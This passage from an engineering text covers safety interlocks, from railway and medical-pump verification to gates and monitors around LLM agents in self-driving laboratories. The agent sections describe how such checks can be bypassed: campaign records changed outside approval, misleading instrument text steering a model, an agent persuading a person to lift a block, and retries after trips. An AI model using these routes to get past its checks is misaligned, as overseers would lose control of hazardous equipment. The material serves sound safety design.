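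The distinction between controllable and uncontrollable events also exposes a weakness in Chen and Motet's treatment of the reactor. They combine the computer's automaton with the rule that opening the water valve must follow opening the catalyst valve, and keep only the sequences that satisfy both. This removes the transition in which the low-oil signal arrives between the two steps. But no rule can stop the signal from arriving then, so an engineer still has to decide what the computer does with it, for example storing it until the water valve is open.

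In the original theory, a supervisor can only enable or disable events, and the plant determines which enabled event happens. That describes a permissive well but not a trip, which has to make something happen. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) lets the supervisor force certain events ahead of uncontrollable ones. It proves that a maximally permissive, nonblocking supervisor still exists and gives an algorithm for computing one, with two small case studies. In practice, the forced event has to happen before the uncontrollable one, and the Therac-25's shutdown came too late.

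Large plants have too many states for a single supervisor, so engineers often compute one for each requirement. *Secure Recovery Procedure for Manufacturing Systems using Synchronizing Automata* (2020) points out that even if each supervisor is nonblocking on its own, the team must still check that they are nonblocking together. For instance, one interlock may hold the truck until the loader is in its parking place, while another holds the loader until the truck has gone, so neither can move.

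### Railway interlockings

Railways have used these methods more than most industries. According to *Models for formal methods and tools* (ter Beek, 2025), railway safety standards highly recommend formal methods, the general name for such mathematical techniques, but no single technique or tool has become dominant.

*Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (2024) describes a station's interlocking as a very elaborate mutual exclusion protocol, which makes it similar to the bay's two permits. The researchers first tried to check the software configured for one station, but the model was too large, and a successful check would have covered only that station. They therefore turned to the generic logic, which applies to a class of stations.

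Proofs about generic logic usually rely on induction instead of a search. The engineer finds a statement, called an invariant, that is true at the start and that every possible step keeps true. It is then true in every reachable state, however many there are. The bay shows why this takes some thought. "The truck never moves with the loader inside" is true, but it is not enough for the induction. It also holds when the truck is parked, the loader is inside and the truck has a permit, and one step later the truck could be moving. A stronger invariant works:

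- at most one machine has a permit;
- if the truck is moving, it has its permit;
- if the loader is inside, it has its permit.

Each of the three rules preserves the invariant. The truck cannot be moving while the loader is inside, because both would then have permits, which the invariant's first line excludes. The invariant holds in exactly the five reachable states.

*Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) applies induction to 26 British main-line interlockings with a tool called SafeCap. SafeCap checks 55 signalling principles, such as the rule that a set of points may move only when the track over it is clear. For each principle and each possible update to the interlocking's state, it tries to prove that the update preserves the principle.

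| Project | Routes | Sets of points | Signals | State updates | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 140 | 48 | 83 | 11,078 | 37 |
| Y | 64 | 29 | 92 | 4,462 | 3 |
| Z | 190 | 64 | 84 | 112,560 | 265 |

Project X required about 55 × 11,078, or 609,000, small proofs, which is manageable, whereas a typical interlocking has around 2²⁰⁰⁰ potential states. Station size is a poor guide to the effort. Z had about a third more routes than X but took seven times as long, which Iliasov and colleagues attribute to the program's complexity.

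In six trials, SafeCap consistently found known errors, some of them planted, in minutes rather than the weeks that manual checking would take. The other 20 interlockings belonged to live projects. The violations SafeCap reported included plain errors, deliberate exceptions (such as letting one train couple to another) and false alarms. Others were what Iliasov and colleagues call vulnerabilities, where the logic is safe only because of some other rule, and an engineer could make it dangerous by changing seemingly unrelated data. The Therac-20's software depended on its circuits in the same way. The prover failed on fewer than one in 10,000 of the provable statements, but in project X even that rate could mean up to 60 false alarms. When the paper appeared, SafeCap only supplemented manual checks and tests.

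The most ambitious recent result covers every permitted layout at once. In *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems*, Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian railway operator RFI on a system that authorises maintenance workers to enter the line. The model, including its specifications, was between 11,000 and 14,000 lines long. They proved 25 safety properties, each stating that the system gives no authorisation when its inputs are unsafe. Twenty-one worked directly as invariants, and the other four had to be strengthened by hand, as the bay's did.

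Proving all 25 properties took about eight minutes with the fastest method and more than four and a half hours with the earlier one. Most of the time was saved by proving each property over a component's complete step instead of over each transition separately. These times exclude checking the code summaries that the proofs rely on.

Engineers then need to check only that a specific railway's layout satisfies the stated constraints. The properties hold at the end of each control cycle, which is enough if the system sends its outputs only then. Cimatti and colleagues leave progress properties for future work, so the proof does not rule out a request that waits forever. They also have not yet shown that the model matches the C code in service, although the same toolchain generates both from one description.

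A failed induction proof doesn't show whether the logic or the invariant is at fault. Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Formal Analysis of a Railway Signaling Block Designed in AIDA*, which covers the software that sets the colours of RFI's signals. The prover reported only that it could not complete the proof, while a model checker found additional violations and returned a readable sequence of steps for each. The two methods work well together because the model checker can find mistakes in a small version, and induction can then cover railways of every size.

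Cappart, Limbrée and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Interlocking Systems Using Statistical Model Checking*, include the progress requirement that no train stay stopped in a station forever. They note that conventional model checking does not scale to large stations. They add that simulating likely scenarios does scale, but does not prove that all the interesting scenarios have been included. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) used custom algorithms to check 137 safety properties on an interlocking of realistic size.

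### Stopping a painkiller pump

In a hospital, the timing of an interlock can matter as much as its logic. A patient-controlled pump delivers an opioid and gives an extra dose when the patient presses a button. Too much of the drug can stop the patient's breathing. The pump limits the dose, but these limits may not prevent an overdose if somebody programs the pump wrongly, loads the wrong concentration or presses the button for the patient. Nurses can't watch continuously. *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia* cites an estimate that when staff record vital signs every four hours, patients usually go unmonitored more than 90% of the time.

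Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and their colleagues designed an interlock for this pump. A pulse oximeter clipped to the patient's finger measures blood oxygen. A computer called the supervisor receives the readings over a network and stops the pump if the oxygen falls below an alarm level. The stop has to take effect before the oxygen reaches a lower, critical level. Mangharam and Pappas list the worst-case delays in *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS*.

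| Source of delay | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Oximeter | 1.0 |
| Network | 0.5 |
| Supervisor | 0.2 |
| Pump's response to the command | 0.1 |
| Pump coming to a stop | 2.0 |
| Drug's delayed effect on the patient | 10.0 |
| **Total** | **13.8** |

The total must not exceed t_crit, the shortest time in which a patient can go from the alarm level to the critical one. In the simplest patient model, oxygen falls along the curve C + A·e^(−αt), where C is the level it eventually approaches and α is how fast it falls. If H₁ is the alarm level and H₂ the critical level, then

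t_crit = (1/α) × ln[(H₁ − C)/(H₂ − C)].

With invented values of C = 70%, H₁ = 90%, H₂ = 85% and α = 0.02 per second, t_crit is 14.4 seconds, and the pump stops with 0.6 seconds to spare. If another patient's oxygen fell a quarter faster, t_crit would be 11.5 seconds and the pump would stop too late. Faster electronics would hardly help, because the oximeter, network, supervisor and pump response account for only 1.8 seconds of the delay. Raising the alarm level to 92% would give the second patient 15.3 seconds, but would cause more false alarms and interrupt pain relief more often.

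Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues (2012) combined simulation and model checking in *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems*. A detailed simulation of the continuous behaviour of the drug and the patient supplied the timing figures and let the team study the effects of faults. They then used the model checker UPPAAL on a simpler model, which kept the timing but left out the physiology. They verified that the patient never reaches the critical region, that the pump stops once the patient enters the alarm region, and that oxygen levels that fall below a set threshold eventually recover. They also show that the link between the two models errs on the side of safety. The proof still depends on the accuracy of the timing value t_crit, and Mangharam and Pappas list a better patient model first among their future work.

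The 0.5-second limit for the network assumes that messages arrive. An earlier paper from the group, *Toward Patient Safety in Closed-Loop Medical Device Systems*, found that a simple controller from the literature could not guarantee the patient's safety under certain failures. If the network loses the stop command, the pump keeps running. The remedy was to replace start and stop commands with permission to run for a limited time. *A Safety Argument Strategy for PCA Closed-Loop Systems* (Feng, King and colleagues, 2014) calls each permission a ticket. A ticket's duration depends on how long the pump can run before it could endanger the patient. If the network fails, the ticket expires and the pump stops. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a related design in which the supervisor sends each device several commands in advance. A device that receives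 no further commands carries out the ones it has, then switches to a fail-safe mode.

Expiring permission suits the pump because the pump can safely stop, at least for a while. Mangharam and Pappas note that an insulin pump has no such simple option, since blood sugar can be too high as well as too low. Expiring permission would also work less well in the loading bay, where a loader whose permit ran out inside the trailer would still be in the truck's way.

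Feng and colleagues point out that a wrong ticket can do little harm if the pump handles tickets correctly, because a ticket can stop the pump but can't make it deliver more than it would on its own. They also warn that staff may check patients less often or prescribe more aggressively because they trust the interlock. Neither the simulation nor the model checker had a component for this behavior.

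*Specification and Verification of Timing Properties in Interoperable Medical Systems* (2020) models the timing of messages in an interlock that uses a capnometer as well as an oximeter. The capnometer measures the carbon dioxide the patient breathes out and can reveal trouble that the oximeter misses, but the team also has to bound the delays of its messages.

### Sensors and surroundings

In a proof, "truck parked" is a fact, but the interlock has only a switch, which a fallen pallet could close. Proofs about real systems have the same gap. Cimatti and colleagues also proved, in 18 seconds, that a robot controller with any number of sensors never decides to move in a direction where it perceives an obstacle. If every sensor misses the obstacle, the robot can hit it without violating this property.

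Iliasov and colleagues list the conditions under which their railway results apply. The trackside equipment must match the plans, the wires must match the functions in the data, and points that the plans show moving together must actually move together. They prove that the program follows signalling principles, and rely on expert review and long experience for the claim that those principles keep trains apart. They don't try to prove that trains never collide, partly because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass red signals.

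A team can also test how much a proof depends on its assumptions about people. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) models another painkiller pump, which must not deliver the drug after a power failure because it can no longer monitor the dose. The pump satisfies this requirement if the nurse always plugs it in, turns it on, programs it, gives the treatment, turns it off and unplugs it, in that order. It violates the requirement if somebody unplugs it during treatment and the battery runs out.

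## Learned components and AI agents behind interlocks

To prove that an interlock works, an engineer needs to know what each component does with every input it can receive. Nobody can list this for the bay's person detector. Its software is a learned component, so its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. There are 256^1,000,000 possible images of a million pixels with 256 brightness levels each, and the program contains no explicit rule for identifying which of them show a person.

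The detector still fits on the input/output diagram. An image goes in, and "person present" or "bay clear" comes out. But to work out what would follow from a deviation, an analyst has to assume that the receiving component follows its specification, and the detector's specification may be only "detect people". The team can find out only by testing whether it detects a man in a grey coat kneeling behind a pallet.

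### Failure questions for a trained model

In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) adapted the usual failure questions to the cameras and trained models of driverless cars. They considered SHARD's five guide words too coarse because SHARD assumes simple flows, such as a single number, and a street scene is much richer. They returned to the longer HAZOP list and gave each word a meaning for perception. The table shows most of their list, with invented examples from the bay.

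| Guide word | Meaning for perception | In the bay |
|---|---|---|
| No | Misses something relevant | Nobody detected behind the truck |
| As well as | Reports something that is not there | A reflection on the wet floor counts as a person |
| More, less | Reports too many or too few objects | Two people walking close together count as one |
| Other than | Puts an object in the wrong class | A worker bending down becomes a pallet |
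| Reverse | Gets a direction or sign wrong | Someone approaching seems to be leaving |
| Late | Detects too late for a safe response | The truck can no longer stop |
| Intermittent | Detects in some images but not in others | A person disappears each time the loader passes |

They added "intermittent" and use the Uber crash in Tempe as an example of both late and intermittent detection. The lost tracking record in that crash is a reason for an analyst to also trace how the next component handles an unstable detection.

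Many perception errors do no harm. Molloy and McDermid give the example of a Tesla that displayed a cloud as a crossing truck. The false truck would probably have vanished as the car drove on. Another Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, and a car that slows down for that reason may be hit from behind. Because the consequences depend so much on the situation, Molloy and McDermid apply the guide words to one scenario at a time. With ten guide words and a dozen scenarios, that makes 120 questions about a single flow.

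The answers can also lead to unfamiliar remedies, such as adding pictures of people lying down to the training data. Trained models are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in training, so their confidence scores are least reliable in the scenes that worry the team. Accepting "bay clear" only when the model's confidence is high is therefore a weak safeguard.

Molloy and McDermid illustrate their method with a partial analysis of a lane-keeping system but do not measure whether it finds more hazards than the older lists. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues also think SHARD's guide words need reinterpreting for AI, and perhaps additions, but leave that to future work. Even a perfect list would show only how a detector can fail, and there is no generally accepted way to establish how often it will.

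### A simple component in front of the actuator

Engineers commonly place a small component with written rules between the learned component and the actuator, and verify the small one thoroughly. The US Department of Defense coined the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point where an operator or a program reviews what the system's software plans to do and can approve it or step in. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and state, so engineers can test it with ordinary methods. The term also covers a human who approves each action, even though people are not deterministic.

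Changes to the model still need to be controlled, even with a checkpoint in place. If a machine keeps learning after it has been validated, its decision logic changes and the validation no longer holds. The machine may even create new states and modes, leaving a mode interlock's list of permitted changes incomplete. The US Department of Defense therefore wants newly learned behaviour kept away from safety functions until it has been validated, and wants operators to be able to switch learning off. For the same reason, the bay's team should treat each new version of the person detector as a new component, even if the supplier calls it an update.

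Aviation has a more specific version of the checkpoint, called run-time assurance. It works as follows:

1. A monitor with trusted inputs watches the learned function.
2. If the monitor detects an invalid input or an unsafe output, it triggers a switch.
3. The switch hands control to a simpler backup.

Engineers have to develop the monitor, switch and backup to a higher standard than the function they surround. Civil aviation grades this rigour from A, the strictest, to E. Under current practice, conventional software can be developed to only level C if the monitor and backup around it meet level A. Fenn and colleagues point out that relaxing the level for a learned function would require the monitor to detect every failure of the function under all operating conditions, and they doubt that this is feasible.

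They do find compelling evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation, and cite a system that automatically keeps an aircraft from flying into the ground. The method suits that task because a program can compare the aircraft's path with the terrain, and the obvious response is to pull up. A person detector is much harder to monitor. To catch a false "bay clear", the monitor would itself have to detect the person. Monitors that look for unfamiliar images are often trained models too, and the detector can still be wrong about an image that resembles its training data.

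Fenn and colleagues also examine a method with a mathematical guarantee. It enlarges the box that a detector draws around each object so that the box contains the whole object, basing the enlargement on the errors measured in training. This corrects a badly placed box, but it can't help when the detector misses a person, because there is no box to enlarge.

The backup can also cause problems, since it may perform worse than the learned function and the switch itself can be hazardous. If the backup could do the whole job equally well, the engineers would have to justify using the learned function.

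The person detector in the bay shouldn't be able to remove a protection by itself, but it can. During the last metre of docking, its "bay clear" report stops the approaching dock from triggering emergency braking, so one wrong output from this trained model is enough. The team could add a pressure mat, which needs no training, along the foot of the dock, where the back of the trailer hangs over the floor and its wheels never reach. The truck would then dock only if the mat is unloaded and the detector reports a clear bay. The detector could still stop the truck, but could no longer clear it to dock by itself. The mat would cause more false stops, because it can't distinguish a person from a dropped pallet.

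### Laboratories with an agent as planner

An error in a planner can do more damage than one in a detector because the planner chooses the actions. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) defines a self-driving laboratory as one that autonomously selects, executes and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain. He traces the modern form to Eve, a robot built for early-stage drug discovery. In many newer laboratories the planner is an agent, a program in which a large language model chooses steps and calls other software to carry them out. King warns that such systems could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

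Several designs from 2026 put checks between the agent and the instruments, but they differ widely in how much the agent can request. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in Toronto that can choose only which samples to measure. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent combine a laboratory's individual commands into experiments. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a framework for agents that plan whole procedures.

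| | Liu and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | *Safe-SDL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent may send** | Requests to measure samples in an approved campaign | Named commands with parameters | Requests to change the laboratory's state |
| **What checks them** | The agent's software, the records service and a program on the instrument's computer | A validator, then the limits in each device's driver | A simulation, a set of constraints and a real-time filter |
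| **Agent cannot reach** | The instrument directly, or the approval of its own campaign | The device-control code during a run | The hardware, except through these checks |
| **Evidence** | One physical campaign and 23 replays | Use in several laboratories, without safety measurements | Published benchmarks and cases from other systems |

The Toronto campaign was a search for the best way to make a dye. People prepared 28 samples, and the agent decided the order in which an instrument analysed them. A researcher first approved the objective, the method, the samples and the number of injections, each of which is one measurement, and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent didn't need approval for individual steps, and at one point it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

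The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One was an attempt to use the instrument before the researcher had given permission. The others involved duplicate campaigns, repeated requests, samples already in the queue, a full queue, and an instrument that another session was using. These refusals show that the checks operate in practice, but they provide little evidence about how the checks handle dangerous requests, since none of the 12 seems likely to have hurt anyone.

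Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. It is designed to block new requests but let an injection already under way finish, so it is a permissive rather than a trip. That is probably acceptable for an instrument that analyses a fifth of a microlitre at a time, but it would not be for a reactor.

The agent was still useful despite its narrow role. Liu and colleagues replayed the stored measurements with a limit on the number of injections. When the limit was eight or more, the agent identified the best sample every time, typically reaching it at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. They ran at most three replays per limit, all on the same plate of samples, and did not compare the agent with other systematic search methods.

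Ren and colleagues draw the boundary at the driver, the software that operates one device. Engineers review each driver, and the agent can use only the driver's public commands. The validator checks that each command exists and has the required inputs, with values of the right type and within the allowed range. An agent may help write a new driver, but the driver goes into service only after a review and a restart, never during an experiment. Ren and colleagues state that the system does not certify chemical safety, which they leave to interlocks, laboratory procedures and human approval.

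### A filter for the agent's commands

*Safe-SDL* treats each request somewhat like a database transaction. The system reserves the equipment, simulates the request, checks the simulated result against the safety limits, carries out the request, and confirms that the laboratory has reached the intended state. A filter also corrects commands in real time while the hardware is running.

The filter uses a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive when the laboratory is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Among the commands that satisfy

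d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

the filter chooses the one closest to what the agent asked for. The constant *γ* sets how quickly the system may approach the limit.

Suppose a flask's temperature *T* must stay below 80 °C, so *h* = 80 − *T*. If the heater raises the temperature by *u* degrees per minute and nothing else affects it, then d*h*/d*t* = −*u*, and the rule becomes *u* ≤ *γ*(80 − *T*). With *γ* = 0.1 per minute, the heater may add up to two degrees per minute at 60 °C but only half a degree at 75 °C. An agent that requests one degree per minute therefore gets the full amount at 60 °C but only half a degree per minute at 75 °C.

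Now suppose the reaction itself heats the flask by another two degrees per minute. At 75 °C the rule becomes *u* ≤ 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the equipment has to cool the flask by at least 1.5 degrees per minute. If it can't cool that fast, no available command satisfies the rule. The filter works only if the controls have enough influence over the quantity being limited.

The simulation should catch such cases earlier. In the paper's example, an agent requests to inject all the catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a jump to 300 °C, the system rejects the request, and the agent proposes adding the catalyst in drops over 30 minutes. The prediction is only as accurate as the model of the reaction, and *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that new reactions need cautious assumptions until someone has measured them.

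A database can undo a bank transfer that fails halfway, but catalyst that has already entered the flask stays there. "Abort" therefore needs its own safe state, which for a hot reaction may mean keeping the cooling and stirrer running.

*Safe-SDL* supports its case with benchmarks in which language models overlooked laboratory hazards. These are good evidence that laboratories need some protection, but they do not test the protection it proposes. The catalyst example is a timeline, not measurements from a controlled test. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (October 2026) still described Safe-SDL as a proposed gate for its own system and listed hardware and safety validation as remaining work.

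### Permitted steps in a dangerous order

A range check tests one command at a time, so it can miss dangerous sequences. If an agent may add up to 50 millilitres per command to a 200-millilitre flask, five permitted commands can overflow it. Emptying either bleach or acid into a waste bottle may be safe, but emptying both into the same bottle releases chlorine gas. A team can't approve every sequence in advance, because even 20 commands make about ten trillion sequences of ten steps.

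Some designers openly limit what an interlock guarantees. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes an agent that writes programs for a physics experiment that traps charged atoms, and a filter that checks each call before it reaches the equipment. The filter guarantees only hardware limits, such as a cap on radio-frequency power. It does not check whether the sequence of operations makes sense.

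A better gate keeps a record of what has already happened. *LabEvolver* (2026) lets an action through only if the request is well formed, fits the current stage of the experiment and is physically possible in the present state. For example, its gate stops a robotic arm from picking up a pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed record at Google. The system, VERID, maintains a model of the laboratory that includes the volume in each container and the position of each lid. Every block of commands must run successfully on a copy of this model before the robots start. VERID can therefore reject a command to draw liquid from a container that an earlier step emptied. It also stopped an agent from lowering eight pipette tips, which span 72.0 millimetres,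 into a trough 71.2 millimetres long.

The same study shows what such a model can miss. An agent planned a series of dilutions that should each have halved a dye's concentration. The plan went ahead, but for three of the four dyes each step reduced the concentration only by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a human operator found the cause by watching the video. The pipettes had been working at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected without mixing. After a correction, the factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

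VERID's simulator tracks volumes and positions, which don't show whether dye has been mixed. The mistake did little harm because Delley and colleagues used only dyes and water. With reactive chemicals, an unmixed layer could react all at once when a later, permitted command starts the stirrer.

Checks can also come from written laboratory rules. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) translated such rules into conditions that software can test while an agent works. The rate of unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%, which is still far too high for the method to be the only protection.

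If a gate tracks only a few facts, a team can use model checking to examine every order of commands, as with the bay's permits. The result covers only the facts in the model, so it would also miss unmixed dye.

Giving the agent fewer kinds of action is often simpler. The Toronto agent can't mix anything, so no order of its requests can combine two incompatible chemicals. Liu and colleagues plan to let it choose which samples to prepare next, and the order of its requests will then matter again. They suggest that a separate chemical-safety agent could assess the hazards before a researcher approves a campaign. That agent would also be a learned component, so its approval alone should not be enough to start a reaction.

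### Paths that nobody drew

A gate checks only what passes through it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly closed tests of its models to the open internet. A diagram of such a test that looked accurate would have shown no connection between the model and the outside world.

The Toronto laboratory found a smaller gap. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every sample, which required raising the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly into the campaign record. The change was harmless and the researcher was entitled to make it, but it showed that the record could be changed without going through the approval step.

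Where each check runs also matters. In the design that Liu and colleagues describe, the agent's own software process checks the emergency stop and the campaign limits, and it made nine of the 12 refusals. The program on the instrument's computer checks that the instrument is free, the queue has room and the method is on the approved list. A request that reached that computer by another route would apparently go through only this second set of checks. Repeating the emergency stop and campaign limit checks there would apply them to such requests too.

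A link in a diagram can also carry more than its label suggests. A language model reads an instrument's error message as text, and misleading text can change what the model does next, even if the link is labelled as feedback. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* allows for this and does not rely on the agent's cooperation. An agent can also get around a block by persuading a person. When the software refused the Toronto agent's early request, the agent posted the request in the project's chat room for the researcher to review. This was the right thing to do, but a persuasive and mistaken message could get a block lifted in the same way.

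To find paths missing from the diagram, a team can start at the instrument and work backwards, listing every program, account, cable and person able to send it a command. The team can then check that forbidden connections don't exist by trying to reach the instrument, the campaign record and the internet from the agent's computer and confirming that each attempt fails. The dash on the diagram is then based on a test rather than an assumption. The team has to repeat the test whenever the network changes.

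### Interlocks that no planner can override

A pressure relief valve opens at its set pressure no matter which program, account or person raised the pressure. The main argument for hardware interlocks around an agent is that designers don't have to foresee the sequence of commands or the path they take, as long as the danger produces a physical condition that the device can sense. *Safe-SDL* recommends relief valves and rupture disks for pressure vessels because they work even if the whole control system fails. Hardware can also act when people don't have time to, such as during one technique for making materials that heats them above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds.

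An interlock has this independence only if the agent has no link to its settings, reset or bypass. If the agent can change a cut-out's temperature limit over the network, the limit is only as reliable as the agent. The reset needs particular care because agents tend to retry. The Toronto agent resubmitted its requests when the instrument was busy, which is sensible for a queue, but doing the same after an interlock trips would resemble the Therac-25 operators pressing "P" to resume treatment after a malfunction.

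The same separation would work in the loading bay. If an agent scheduled the warehouse's deliveries, it could request the turn for the truck or the loader, but the interlock would still grant or refuse each request.

Some laboratories already separate the agent's powers from those of people on site. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an agent can start a campaign remotely, but only after a technician has certified the equipment layout. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent operates a machine that deposits thin films, and the agent's commands pass through the same interlocks as commands from the operators' panels. Those interlocks are part of the control software, so they depend on that software working correctly.

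Hardware interlocks make a laboratory less flexible. A cut-out at 80 °C blocks even safe reactions that need 90 °C until a technician changes it. If it needs changing every week, someone will eventually bypass it. Hardware also senses only a few things, such as heat, pressure or an open door, and can't detect that two unlabelled bottles hold incompatible chemicals. The thin-film laboratory keeps several of its process rules as policy, including limits on how fast the power may rise and the need for human approval of new materials, presumably because the right values depend on the experiment.

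When *La Agente Óptima* cannot determine whether a process is still running, it reports "unknown" and does not stop the campaign, because stopping it on a false alarm would ruin the experiment. That is reasonable when only the experiment is at stake, but "unknown" has to count as unsafe for any condition that protects people.

A laboratory can keep some flexibility with two sets of limits. Hardware enforces the outer limits, which depend on what the equipment and the room can withstand. Software enforces tighter limits for each campaign, and a researcher can change these through an approval step that the agent cannot perform.

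The laboratory can also limit what it supplies. Suppose the agent has only one small bottle of a reagent, and using all of it at once would warm the flask by no more than 30 degrees. If the flask starts at 20 °C and the heater is disconnected, no sequence of commands involving that reagent can take the flask above 50 °C. Nobody has to predict the agent's plan or track its earlier steps. But the agent can run only small experiments, and a person has to replace the bottle.

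## From diagram and interlocks to a safety assessment

Before the loading bay opens, someone has to decide whether its diagram, question tables and interlocks make it safe enough to use. In many industries the developer must first write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An assessor, preferably independent of the designers, then looks for weaknesses in the case.

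Getting from a diagram to "acceptably safe" takes six premises:

1. The system's boundary and operating conditions are right.
2. Every interaction that matters is on the diagram.
3. The analysis found the hazardous ones.
4. The team removed each of these, blocked it with an interlock, or accepted it with reasons.
5. The interlocks work when needed.
6. All this is true of the system as deployed.

If all six premises are true, the team has deliberately dealt with every hazardous interaction. The argument fails if any premise is false, so strong evidence for the interlocks can't compensate for gaps in the diagram. The bay may still be safe if a premise is false, because a missing flow can be harmless, but the argument no longer shows that it is. If an assessor is 95% sure of each premise and the doubts are independent, the probability that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

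The argument also covers only interactions between components, so the safety case must separately address hazards that arise within a single component, such as a battery fire in the loader.

### The boundary and operating conditions

An assessor will want a written description of where and when the system may operate, and evidence that the description is detailed enough. Hawkins and colleagues call this an operational domain model. In their example of an office robot, listing "walls" is not enough, because a laser sensor may miss a wall made of translucent material. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they list children and adults separately. Too much detail, however, produces too many combinations. Ten features with three possible values each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

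In the bay, the word "trailer" similarly leaves out that some trailers have a tail lift, a loading platform that can stick out behind the floor. A tail lift could press the dock switch while the trailer's floor is still 30 centimetres from the dock, and the interlock would let the loader drive into the gap. The team could turn such trailers away at the gate or move the switch to a place that only the floor can reach.

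Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list everything an autonomous system will meet in an open environment such as an urban street. They recommend comparing the list of scenarios with data from systems already in the field, and designing the system to cope with events that nobody listed. They also describe a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions in which the system may operate after a failure. For example, a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors may still carry its passengers to a safe place, but only at low speed.

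This reply is more convincing for a warehouse than for a street, because the warehouse operator controls what enters the bay. The safety assessment still has to cover people and things that have no part in the task, such as a driver from the next bay who takes a shortcut.

### Every interaction that matters

Some gaps in a diagram are easy to check for. JPL's *Software Requirements Checklist* includes checks that every output goes to another function or crosses an external interface, and that the requirements cover interfaces with people and procedures as well as hardware and software. *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, adds questions about what the software does when an input is out of range or never arrives. These questions help with flows that someone has already written down, but an assessor has to compare the diagram with something else to find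 out how many flows are missing.

Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, made such a comparison for Pratt & Whitney's PW4098 aircraft engine. They interviewed experts on the engine's design and drew up a square table of its 54 components. An entry marked where one component depended on another in at least one of five ways: spatial, structural, material, energy or information. The experts identified 569 of these interfaces.

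Each component had its own design team. Sosa and colleagues separately asked the teams which others they had gone to for technical information, and found 423 such contacts. If the table of interfaces was complete and the teams were talking about the right things, the contacts should have matched the interfaces. The table below compares them for all 54 × 53 = 2,862 ordered pairs.

| | Experts identified an interface | Experts identified none |
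|---|---|---|
| **Team reported contact** | 349 | 74 |
| **Team reported no contact** | 220 | 2,219 |

The 74 contacts without an interface, 17% of all contacts, are the best clue to which interfaces the experts missed. Some don't indicate a missed interface. For instance, two teams may talk because their components affect each other through a third. But 25 of the 74 were between teams working on different parts of the engine that the experts considered fairly self-contained, and many of these 25 corresponded to real interfaces, some of them critical, that the experts had not identified.

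The figures also give a rough estimate of how many interfaces appeared in neither set. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and then checking what share of a second catch has marks. If every contact reflected a real interface, the experts had identified 349 of those 423 interfaces, or about 83%. If they had found the same share of all interfaces, the engine had about 690, including about 47 in neither set. The estimate could be too high because some contacts did not reflect a direct interface, or too low because an obvious interface is likely to appear in both sets.

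The 220 interfaces without contact, 39% of the total, are a different problem, since they were in the table but the teams did not discuss them directly. The teams may not have neglected all of them, because information may have come through another team, including six integration teams that the comparison left out. In a supplement to the paper, Sosa and colleagues report that teams discussed 81% of the interfaces within their own group but only 48% of those with other groups. Across groups, they discussed 54% of the strong interfaces and 45% of the weak ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Engineers later confirmed that they had perceived many of the strong ones as weak.

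Two missed interfaces caused expensive problems. One overloaded parts in early tests and forced a redesign. The other shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody discovered this until the first engines had entered service.

This evidence comes from one project, which measured contact between teams rather than hazards. But the engine was a new version of an existing design, and the company's own experts described it. The diagram for a truck and a loader from different companies, working together in a bay for the first time, would probably be less complete.

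*The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality* applied a similar comparison to a car company and used warranty repairs to measure the consequences. Wallace Hopp, a co-author, told the trade magazine Reliable Plant that inadequate communication explained roughly 20% of design problems. Managers had told him that about 40% of quality problems came from design, so inadequate communication would explain about 8% of all quality problems. Most warranty repairs have nothing to do with safety, but a missed interface can lead to safety problems as well as repairs.

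In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Voyager had 87 safety-related errors and Galileo had 122. For each one, Lutz looked for the fault in the program, the human error behind it, and the weakness in the development process that had made the human error likely.

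The large majority of the interface faults came from poor communication between a development team and others, often between programmers and systems engineers, rather than within a team. The most common underlying problem was that engineers had not adequately identified or understood the interface. Programmers also worked with incomplete documentation of how the hardware behaved.

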